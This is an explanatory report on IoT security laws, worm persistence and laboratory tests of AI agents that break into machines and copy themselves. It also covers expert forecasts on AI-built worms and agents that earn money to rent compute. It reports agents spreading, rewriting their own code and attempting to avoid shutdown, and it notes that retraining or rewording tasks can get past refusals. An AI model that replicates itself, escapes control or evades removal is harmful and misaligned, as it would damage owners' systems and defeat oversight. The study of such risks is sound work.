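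Compliance also varied by product. Thirteen of 16 makers of Wi-Fi and networking equipment had a policy, compared with 30 of 91 makers of home security products. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya’ Gonna Call?* gives more favourable results, with 54 of 75 makers offering an easily found contact, but it covered only popular devices. Offering a contact does not guarantee that a maker will fix the problems people report.

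The figures for shops provide a rough test of the UK law:

| Location of shops | Makers of popular products with a policy, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 73% | 86% |
| Four other European countries | 61% | 77% |
| United States | 45% | 78% |

British shops did best in both years, but the largest rise was in the United States, which has no equivalent national law. The British law may have contributed to that rise, since a maker that writes a policy for Britain can use it everywhere. The researchers changed how many makers they sampled from each shop, so the trends are less reliable than the 2025 levels. Better evidence of the law's effect is that the number of makers meeting its standard for reporting flaws more than doubled in 2024, the year it took effect, and that some of the new policies mention it by name.

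No published study appears to have measured whether any of these laws reduced infections. An effect would be hard to detect this early. If owners replace a tenth of their devices each year, only about a quarter of British devices were bought after April 2024, and some of those may break the rules. The number of infected devices can also change several-fold within months when operators find a new exploit. A fairer test would compare infection rates for older and newer models of the same brand.

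Some data for such a test exist. TU Delft's *Infected IoT Devices* describes a monitor that has recorded infections on Dutch networks since 2019, with an average of about 123 infected devices a day over 13 months. But splitting so few infections by brand and age would leave very small groups.

The password rules may also matter less now than they would have in 2016. They don't address TV boxes with malware already installed, and a unique login password doesn't protect a device if its debugging service can be accessed without one.

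### Cost, imports and enforcement

Manufacturers told the DSIT researchers that the UK requirements were generally straightforward, apart from stating a support period. Their main complaint was about timing, because the law applies to any product a shop offers for sale and companies feared having to scrap unsold units. The Cyber Resilience Act avoids this by exempting units that manufacturers or importers have already placed on the market, but those units add to the stock of insecure devices.

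Customers will bear some of the costs, though the survey could not establish how much. Door Industry Journal's *Many manufacturers have faced significant challenges in full compliance* (2025) describes continuing difficulties a year after the law took effect. According to TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026), the UK government was asking businesses in August 2026 about costs and problems as part of an interim review.

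National laws are harder to apply to goods from abroad, particularly when nobody can identify the maker. Panesar and colleagues found an unbranded vehicle tracker on Walmart's website. In DSIT's survey of the British market, 88 per cent of brands were available through online marketplaces such as Amazon. Making the marketplace responsible would give regulators a company they can reach. The *Delivery Report 2025/26* from OPSS, Britain's product regulator, describes government plans to do this for product safety generally.

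Restricting imports by country of manufacture is a poor substitute for security requirements. Most of the outdated routers in the KV botnet came from American companies, and Hively (2026), in *There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made*, points out that no fully domestic alternative exists. The US limits could even slow the replacement of old designs, since models authorised earlier can stay on sale while improved ones need approval. They may still reduce a different risk, that of a foreign government tampering with equipment.

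Unenforced rules mainly affect companies that would have behaved well anyway. In 2025/26 OPSS assessed over 100 products and checked more than 200 makers' policies for reporting flaws. It describes the year's work as "building evidence for future enforcement" and mentions advice and corrective action but no fines under the security rules. Advice is a reasonable start for a new regime, but it probably won't be enough, because under a third of makers worldwide meet the standard for reporting flaws.

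### What can be done about old devices

The most serious weakness of these laws is that they leave existing devices in place. A recall could remove some of them, but British regulators can order one only for products that break the rules, which excludes anything sold before April 2024. Owners also have to hear about a recall and give up a device that seems to work. After the Mirai attacks of October 2016, Xiongmai announced a recall of some cameras sold in the United States. Four years later, its products still accounted for 7 per cent of infections where the device's maker was known, though the recall may not have covered those models.

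Internet providers can protect some unpatchable devices without the owner's help by blocking incoming connections to remote-login services. This works best when few customers need those services. It does not clean an infected device, and it would not stop an attack like Kimwolf's, which reached devices from inside the home network.

Mandatory support periods keep new devices patchable for longer, but five years is short for products that people keep for ten. If owners replace a random tenth of their devices each year and every device gets five years of updates, 59 per cent of the devices in use will eventually be past support (0.9^5 = 0.59). Ten years of updates would reduce this to 35 per cent. A device past support is not necessarily vulnerable, because it keeps its unique password and earlier patches, but nobody has to fix flaws found later. The number of unsupported routers and cameras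 will therefore depend largely on whether regulators accept five years for them or insist on the longer period that the Cyber Resilience Act requires for products with longer expected use.

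## Laboratory tests of AI agents that copy themselves

A replicating AI agent needs much more from a computer than Slammer or Mirai did. It has to run an AI model, whose parameters (the numbers it learned in training) take up many gigabytes, or stay in contact with another machine that runs one. In practice, the model has to be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it. Models such as Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers, and an agent based on one of them normally cannot access its own parameters.

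Researchers have tested parts of the process since 2024, and in 2026 agents completed the whole process on isolated or purpose-built machines. The researchers told the agents to spread, so the tests measure ability and are not evidence that an AI system would do this unprompted.

### Copying without a break-in

In the earliest tests, the agent already controlled the machine it was copying to. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai first tested two models, and both copied themselves in at least half of ten trials. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, calls the task rather trivial because the agent only had to copy itself to another location in about 30 routine steps. In March 2025 the Fudan group tested 32 AI systems, and 11 produced a working copy. One, with 32 billion parameters, succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts.

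RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, split replication into separate tasks that covered obtaining computers, getting the model's parameters, installing them elsewhere and keeping access to the new machine. The institute tested seven leading models of the time. They did well at obtaining computers, for example by navigating a cloud company's website, but struggled to install copies and keep access. The institute did not claim that a model able to do every task separately could also do them in sequence.

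### Breaking in first

Palisade Research, a US non-profit that studies risks from AI, combined the two halves. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, describe more than 1,000 runs. An agent on one server had to break into a second through a deliberately vulnerable web application, then install an AI model there along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. A run succeeded if the newly installed model answered requests. For the first target, the results were:

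| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Successes in runs without a refusal | Success rate | Success rate with refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
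| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |

The Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen because they had no access to their own parameters. Claude Opus 4.6's 81 per cent success rate is therefore the rate at which a strong agent installs a weaker one. The copy would have Qwen's abilities and would succeed about 19 per cent of the time on the same target.

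Leaving out refusals is reasonable for the Qwen models, because anyone who has the parameters can retrain a model to stop refusing. Air and colleagues also found that describing the task differently was sometimes enough. The samples are small and the 95 per cent intervals overlap (about 22 to 47 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B and 10 to 33 per cent for the larger Qwen3.5-122B), so the smaller model may not be better. The improvement between generations is much clearer, with Claude's success rate rising from 6 to 81 per cent over three releases in nine months. Newer models probably do better still.

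To keep spreading, a worm's copies must also replicate. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B replicated to a second target in 9 per cent of runs and to a third in 6 per cent. They gained full control of these targets in 94 and 96 per cent of runs, compared with 64 per cent for the original on the first target, but more often failed to install the model afterwards. These rates are hard to compare because the targets differed at each step.

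In a further test, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada and did not intervene again. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next spread to India. Each server had a different flaw. The three steps took 2 hours 41 minutes, an average of 54 minutes each, and the researchers then stopped the experiment. They describe only this one chain. At the 33 per cent success rate from the first target, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 attempts, unless a copy that failed could try again.

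Several things made the task easier than a real attack. Each target had a single, simple flaw and no defences, and the web application stored a password for the whole server, which real web applications rarely do. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. Every target had graphics processors (GPUs) powerful enough to run the model, but most servers on the internet have none. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers with exploitable flaws would be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

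If every copy attacked a new server each hour and succeeded a third of the time, the number of copies would at first double about every two and a half hours, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red. Even this rate assumes that vulnerable GPU servers are plentiful and take no time to find. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a public simulator in which Palisade similarly extrapolates from its laboratory rates rather than measuring actual spread.

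The size of the program also slows its spread. Slammer fitted into a 404-byte packet, whereas the parameters of Qwen3.5-122B are about 119 gigabytes. Sending them takes about 16 minutes at a gigabit a second, and about 13 hours over a home connection with an upload speed of 20 megabits a second. An agent can instead have the new machine download the model from a public site, and some of Palisade's agents did so without any suggestion from the researchers. The site's owner could remove the model, though other copies would probably remain available.

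### Spreading through a company network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that had to find its own targets. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smaller connected devices. In each of 15 runs, they released one agent into the network and left it alone for seven days. The agent used an open-weight model from 2025 that runs on a single GPU.

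On average, the agent correctly identified flaws on 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, gained full control of 23.1 (70 per cent of the network) and installed working copies of itself on 20.4 (62 per cent). Guan and colleagues write that it exploited 73.8 per cent of the network, but that figure is 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 machines on which it identified flaws. The copies reached 5.1 generations on average, and seven in two runs.

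Only 44 per cent of attempts to take over a machine succeeded. The others failed mostly because the agent chose a workable attack but made mistakes in the code. Other copies made up for these failures by trying the difficult machines again.

Average growth in these runs was roughly linear at first and then slowed, unlike a logistic curve, so additional copies apparently did not make the worm spread much faster. The worm may have infected the easiest machines first, leaving harder ones for later copies. The copies also shared a limited set of GPUs for their reasoning, which could have slowed each copy as their number grew. A network of 33 machines is too small to establish how such a worm would grow among thousands.

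Unlike WannaCry, which depended on one flaw, this worm could exploit a range of weaknesses, so a patch for one flaw would have removed only a small part of its vulnerable pool. With each machine counted equally, the agent succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts against documented software flaws and 55 per cent of attempts against weaknesses such as default passwords and faulty settings.

The agent could also use flaws published after its model was trained. The researchers added three machines with flaws from April and May 2026 and let the agent look up public information about the flaws. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the flaws, the information included working instructions for an attack, so the agent did not have to work out those attacks itself. Such an agent would still shorten the time owners have to patch, because it could try a newly published attack without waiting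 for the worm's author to write a new version.

Guan and colleagues made this spread easier in three ways:

- Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw. In a real network the agent would have to search for vulnerable machines among well-protected ones.
- No machine ran anti-virus or other active defences, and nobody tried to remove the worm.
- The copies in the main runs did their reasoning on GPUs that the researchers supplied. In a separate test, the agent managed to set up a model on a captured GPU machine in 69 per cent of 32 attempts.

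Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding or resisting removal. A criminal's version would probably have both, so the test is a poor guide to how quickly defenders would notice such a worm.

The agent rewrote its own program several times after a failed attack. Because it could do this, the researchers had placed their safety controls outside the virtual machines, where the agent could not change them. Outsiders deliberately disabled the kill switch built into WannaCry, and an agent that edits its own code could conceivably disable a built-in kill switch by accident.

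### Running a model on TV boxes

GPU servers are few, and their owners watch them because they are expensive. Household devices are plentiful and neglected, but too weak to run a capable model on their own. In October 2026, the Anthropic report *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examined whether an AI agent could use household devices anyway.

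*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 divided among 15 Android TV boxes, bought for about $55 each. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory and computed only a small part of the model. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a short piece of text, usually a word or part of one. At that speed, 1,000 tokens take 43 minutes. If an agent had to produce 100,000 tokens to copy itself to a new set of devices, an illustrative round figure, generating the text alone would take about three days.

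The researchers installed the model on the boxes themselves, so this test shows that the hardware can run the model, not that an agent could take it over. They tested the other steps separately. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware, which ranged from a small circuit board to a powerful gaming graphics card. Mirai's author had to prepare a version for each kind of processor in advance. An agent that can work out how to run on an unfamiliar device has more possible hosts.

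To test spreading, Anthropic set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Smaller models completed many of the individual steps but not the full sequence.

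However, GLM-5.2 installed a different model with 8 billion parameters, not a copy of itself, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the model in control ran elsewhere. A worm that worked this way would have a central point that defenders could shut down, like a botnet's command server. The models that could complete the process were too large to run on the TV boxes, though Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026.

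The devices in the spreading test also accepted commands through a debugging service without a password. Zhou and Freeman therefore treat their results as an upper bound, and a critic quoted by Nolan regards the experiment as designed to succeed. For TV boxes, the open service is more realistic than it sounds, because Aisuru's operators used the same kind of opening in real homes in 2026. The test did not include breaking into the home network, and an AI agent would have to find a way in, as the operators of Kimwolf and Aisuru did.

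In another experiment, small AI models left notes for later copies. The success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones, though an average for the later generations would be lower. Standard mathematical models of worms assume a constant infection rate, which would not hold for a worm that learned in this way.

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on such devices to have a doubling time of days, though no agent has spread across real TV boxes to test this estimate. They also calculated that a botnet as large as Kimwolf, with two million boxes in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of the model. 华尔街见闻 reports that these copies would together produce 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 high-end data-centre processors. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second per copy, the total would be about 52,000.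 In either case, the botnet would provide less computing power than many companies can rent.

Dividing a model among boxes also makes each copy fragile. If a box runs for 30 days on average before somebody restarts or unplugs it, the first interruption among 15 boxes comes after two days on average. The copy then stops unless another device takes over the missing part. Anthropic's boxes were all on one local network. Few homes have 15 of them, so a copy running in people's homes would have to send its intermediate results between households, which would probably be slower and less reliable.

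### Measured and unmeasured quantities

The tests provide very uneven evidence on the quantities that determine whether a worm burns out or persists:

| Test | Spread rate | Size of the vulnerable pool | Removal rate | Survival after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan | *Empty* | *Empty* | *Empty* | Avoiding shutdown attempted, success rate unclear |
| RepliBench | *Empty* | *Empty* | *Empty* | Separate tasks on keeping access, with weak results |
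| Air and colleagues | 30 to 60 minutes per copy, with the target supplied | *Empty* | *Empty* | *Empty* |
| Guan and colleagues | 20.4 machines in seven days | *Empty* (33 machines by design) | *Empty* (nobody removed the worm) | *Empty* |
| Zhou and Freeman | Doubling in days, by estimate | *Empty* (eight devices by design) | *Empty* | *Empty* |

The missing removal rate is especially important for a slow worm. If an agent's numbers would double every three days without removal, each copy causes 0.23 new infections a day, so the reproduction number is above 1 only if infections last more than 4.3 days on average. For Code Red, at its July 2001 growth rate, the threshold was only 33 minutes. Owners and administrators could never have cleaned machines that fast, but they often clean them within four days.

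Existing malware falls on both sides of that limit. Mirai infections on routers lasted 12 hours on average in early 2018 because a restart removed them. An AI agent with the same weakness would die out. QSnatch infections, which survive restarts, lasted 108 days on average among notified Dutch customers. An agent on TV boxes could therefore gain more from surviving a restart than from spreading twice as fast.

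Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days before a company detects an intruder, which would give a slow agent enough time to spread. That figure covers intrusions in general, and an agent that occupies an expensive GPU and transfers tens of gigabytes may be easier to notice. However, Air and colleagues point out that such GPU use and transfers are normal in companies that work with AI.

Guan and colleagues argue that surviving copies could reinfect machines that defenders had cleaned. This is plausible because the copies share stolen passwords and can use one another's GPUs, but the 15 runs had no defenders and so could not test it. Researchers could test it on a similar isolated network by resetting randomly chosen machines at a fixed rate and recording whether the number of infections settles at a steady level or falls to zero. They could then repeat the runs while also closing the flaw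 the agent had used on each machine, to measure how often it finds another way in.

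## Expert forecasts and arguments on whether replicating AI agents would fade or persist

Nobody has measured how quickly people would remove replicating AI agents, so forecasts rely on expert judgement and comparisons with past worms. The most detailed survey is by Halstead and Righetti, but it covers worms that people build with AI's help, not agents that act on their own.

### A survey on worms built with AI

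Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute and invited 33 people to take part. Of these, 21 answered in July and August 2025, and 17 answered a second round in December and January. Thirteen respondents in each round were "superforecasters", people with high scores in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The others were experts on cybersecurity and AI.

Respondents compared two scenarios. In the first, AI stops improving. In the second, a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to develop an "elite exploit". An elite exploit, such as EternalBlue, is an attack program that takes over a machine remotely with at least administrator rights, needs no action by the user and works on more than 10 million machines. By default, respondents assumed that the AI models had no safeguards and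 that anyone could download them.

In the second scenario, the experts' median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high. Median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The experts gave all these answers in the first round, when AI models were still weak at writing exploits. The sample was small, and some of the experts had commented on drafts of the report.

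Halstead and Righetti also built a model with five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, *p* is the chance that a randomly chosen member is able to launch a destructive worm, multiplied by the chance that at least one member is willing. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅).

Multiplying this by the damage from one attack, which they put at $10 billion to $150 billion, gives the expected loss. For example, if AI raised the chance of an attack from 20 to 30 per cent and an attack cost $50 billion, the expected loss would rise by $5 billion a year. They estimate the increase at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion.

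The model may understate the risk from large groups. If ten willing hackers each have an independent 25 per cent chance of developing the exploit, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94 per cent. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better. On the other hand, the model leaves out any benefit defenders get from AI.

The median expert expected AI to reach the level described in the second scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti write that both dates "now appear conservative", because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model was much better at writing exploits than its predecessors. They did not think AI had already reached that level, because no version of the model without strong safeguards was publicly available.

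The survey covered damage within a year, not how long infections would last. A worm could cause $10 billion in damage and still die out within a week. The survey also excluded worms that can rewrite themselves after release. It is therefore more useful for estimating how often people might release worms than for predicting whether an agent would persist.

### Who launched past worms

Halstead and Righetti expect that at least some individual hackers would release destructive worms if they could. They base this partly on a list of 17 worms for which some public source claimed more than $800 million in damage:

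| Launched by | 1999–2004 | 2007–2008 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, known or suspected | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Organised groups | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| States | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unknown | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Only four of the 17 damaged data. About a quarter were clearly meant to make money, and the motive for nearly a third is unknown.

Halstead and Righetti think individuals disappeared from the list because security improved. Email filters stopped many worms, and a change in default settings raised the share of Windows XP users with current patches from 5 to 90 per cent. Another study estimated that the average effort needed to write malware rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018.

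But individuals kept building botnets. The list omits Mirai and its descendants, and the suspects in the Rapper Bot and Kimwolf cases were 22 and 23 years old. Some people who might once have released a worm for attention may now prefer a botnet they can rent out.

The Shadow Brokers leak also gives some reason to think that individuals lack more than a good exploit. Anyone could download EternalBlue in April 2017, but both major worms that used it came from states. Halstead and Righetti point out that attackers had only about three months before patching made the leaked tools much less effective. With AI, individuals might have had enough time to build a worm.

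If more people can write worms, more will probably release them. Worms could then remain a constant problem even if every outbreak died out, because people would keep starting new ones.

### The case for fading

Those who expect agents to fade can point to the steep early declines of most fast worms and to four further obstacles.

Model files are large, and having to copy one slows an agent's spread, but even a slow worm can last if it spreads faster than people remove it. An agent could also copy only its instructions and notes and use a model on somebody else's server. It would then have much less data to copy, but whoever runs the server could cut off its access.

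The shortage of computers that can run a capable model is probably the most serious obstacle at present. It is likely to ease, because small models are improving and people keep buying more powerful devices. The number of machines an AI agent could run on could therefore grow for years, unlike the number vulnerable to Slammer, which could only shrink.

Halstead and Righetti think modern security systems might detect a single machine scanning a network, because these systems look for unusual behaviour as well as known malicious code. Companies have such systems, but most homes do not. An agent could also avoid scanning by logging in with stolen passwords or choosing targets from files on the infected machine. This would slow its spread further, which matters for an agent whose numbers double only every few days.

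AI can also help defenders, because software makers can use it to find and fix flaws before they release a product. Halstead and Righetti expect this benefit to begin 6 to 12 months after a new AI tool appears, as tested software replaces older versions. They expect attackers to benefit more in the first three months, because AI does little to speed up the installation of patches. The median risk estimate in their survey was lower when defenders had a four-month head start with a new model, though several respondents doubted that this would be long enough.

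Finding flaws also creates work for the people who have to fix them. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) suspected that many AI-discovered flaws remain unfixed because volunteer maintainers cannot keep up with the reports. Even very good defensive AI also cannot install an update for an old camera if the manufacturer never wrote one.

### The case for persisting

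An ordinary worm loses its targets when owners patch the flaw it uses, but an AI agent might find another way in. The earlier infection models can include this. Suppose that owners patch every machine they clean, but that the agent's discoveries make a share ω of the patched machines vulnerable again each day. With *R*₀ as the reproduction number and γ as the daily removal rate, the lasting share of infected machines is

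*I*/*N* = (1 − 1/*R*₀) × ω/(ω + γ).

If *R*₀ is 3, infections last ten days on average and a patched machine stays immune for 100 days, about 6 per cent of machines are infected at any time. If immunity lasts 1,000 days, the share is 0.7 per cent. Slower discovery of new vulnerabilities reduces infections but does not end them as long as *R*₀ is above 1. A small population could still die out by chance after the first wave.

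An agent small enough to spread probably could not discover unknown flaws today. The agent tested by Guan and colleagues exploited newly published flaws, but they did not test whether it could find unknown ones. Defenders may find the same flaws first. Halstead and Righetti note that this would favour defence, but that different models and prompts could lead the two sides to different flaws.

Agents would also need no command server, so police could not stop them by seizing one. Past botnets without central servers were still vulnerable. Defenders replaced the contact lists of GameOver Zeus and Sality, and a single signed update shut down most of Mozi. Copies of an agent would need a channel to share passwords or notes, and defenders might be able to get into it. Copies that never communicate would avoid this weakness, but each would have to learn everything for itself.

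Finally, devices that nobody maintains might help agents persist, though for now they are more useful as a way into a network or as a proxy than as a place to run. Conficker and QSnatch lasted largely because owners did not notice them or did not act. But an old router cannot run a language model, and even 15 TV boxes together ran one at less than a token per second. An agent that used neglected devices as entry points or proxies would still need better hardware elsewhere.

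### The race between patches and exploits

A patch helps attackers as well as defenders, because comparing the old and new versions of a program can reveal the flaw. This comparison used to take experts weeks. WannaCry appeared 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much AI speeds this up. They gave Anthropic's models 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, wrote exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours. It finished the first within an hour, but the Firefox version containing that fix wasn't released until 18 days after the fix became public.

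The model worked on 21 flaws in the core of Windows without source code, using only the program files and other information available on the day of the patch. It wrote eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft's automatic update service for companies typically takes seven days just to offer a patch to 90 per cent of devices.

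None of these exploits would be enough for a worm like WannaCry. The Windows exploits work only if the attacker can already run programs on the machine. The researchers tested the Firefox exploits only on the browser's JavaScript engine, and an attacker would also have to get a user to open a malicious page. But the Windows exploits could help a worm that had already got in by another route. Xiao and colleagues expect devices that are slow or difficult to patch to become even more exposed.

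Attackers already exploit some software flaws within a day of disclosure. Digital Today reports that they exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after disclosure, and a flaw in another program, Marimo, less than ten hours after disclosure.

A much larger emergency began in October 2026 with PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, researchers had found several PHP bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they did not seem exploitable. In 2026 a team at Calif used AI to help develop working exploits. Word leaked before the patches came out on 21 October. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October.

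Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell soon ran into the millions, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked, Constantin (2026) reported on 22 October in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Four days later there was still no widespread exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins on his honeypots, but he had set them up to make the attack easy.

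Patching does not fully explain this outcome, since attacks were also failing before most servers could have had the patch. The flaws were hard to exploit reliably. Sanabria, a security analyst, found that none of the public exploits appeared to work and thought defenders had been lucky. The security company Trail of Bits had developed an exploit that its chief executive said worked on ordinary servers, but the company did not publish it. With BlueKeep, too, unreliable attack code probably gave owners more time.

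The evidence for the following weeks is less clear. On 4 November, the headline of Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) described the exploit as ravaging servers. A month later, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

Some vulnerable software will remain for years. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the flaws affect versions as old as PHP 5.4, but fixes exist only for 7.4 and later. Old routers and storage devices also contain PHP. Sanabria considers these devices low risk unless untrusted networks can reach them, but an attacker already inside a home network, as Kimwolf's operators were, could also reach them.

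### Agents that pay for their computers

All these arguments assume that an agent has to break into computers. METR, a US non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, published an analysis of "rogue replication" in November 2024 in which AI agents outside anybody's control earn money and use it to rent or buy computing power. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents reaching a very large scale. It estimated that they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 per cent of the money criminals make from email scams against businesses.

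The number of such agents would depend on money rather than on the pool of vulnerable machines, and patching would do little to stop them. As an invented example, suppose a new copy costs $1,500 to set up, including a false identity and a deposit, and then earns $50 a day after paying its rent. If cloud companies shut copies down after 30 days on average, each copy earns just enough to pay for one successor. If the average is 20 days, the population shrinks, and if it is 60, the population can double with each generation. The 30-day threshold works like a reproduction number of 1, with account closures as the removal rate.

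These agents may be easiest to stop when they pay for computing power. Online fraud is hard to prevent, but a cloud company can check customers' identities and close suspicious accounts. More copies also leave more traces, and they have to compete with criminals and legitimate businesses that have far more computing power. These obstacles are greater for a population of millions than for a few hundred copies that keep their spending low. Agents could also avoid the large cloud companies by buying their own hardware through intermediaries or using providers that do little to check their customers.

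Past worms offer little guidance on whether replicating AI agents would persist, since none ran on machines that had to be paid for. Criminal botnet operators are a closer comparison because they earn money, rent servers and replace the ones they lose. Several rebuilt their botnets within weeks of a takedown. But police can arrest a human operator, and the threat of prison probably deters others.

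### Which precedents transfer

| Precedent | How well it transfers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid saturation by Code Red and Slammer | Poorly | Agents need much more data and better hardware, so they would spread more slowly |
| Decline after patching | Partly | A patch closes one way in, and an agent may have others |
| Mirai's loss at every restart | Depends on the design | An agent that saves itself to disk could start again |
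| Slow cleanup of Conficker and QSnatch | Well, on devices able to run an agent | It depended mainly on owners' attention |
| Seizure of command servers | Partly | There may be no operator, but agents can depend on hosted models or rented machines |
| Reuse of Mirai's published code | Well | Nobody can recall model parameters that people have already downloaded |

The npm registry's removal of infected packages is a more relevant precedent for containing replicating AI agents than WannaCry's kill switch, because a site that hosts AI models could likewise stop new downloads of a model that an agent uses. The kill switch is a poor precedent because it was specific to one program, and outsiders soon removed it.

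An AI agent that kept changing its methods might last longer than Conficker's slow decline suggests. Conficker's operators stopped updating it in 2009, after which it gained no new ways to spread and defenders could use the same countermeasures for years. However, an agent that kept working would also give the owners of infected computers more reasons to notice it.
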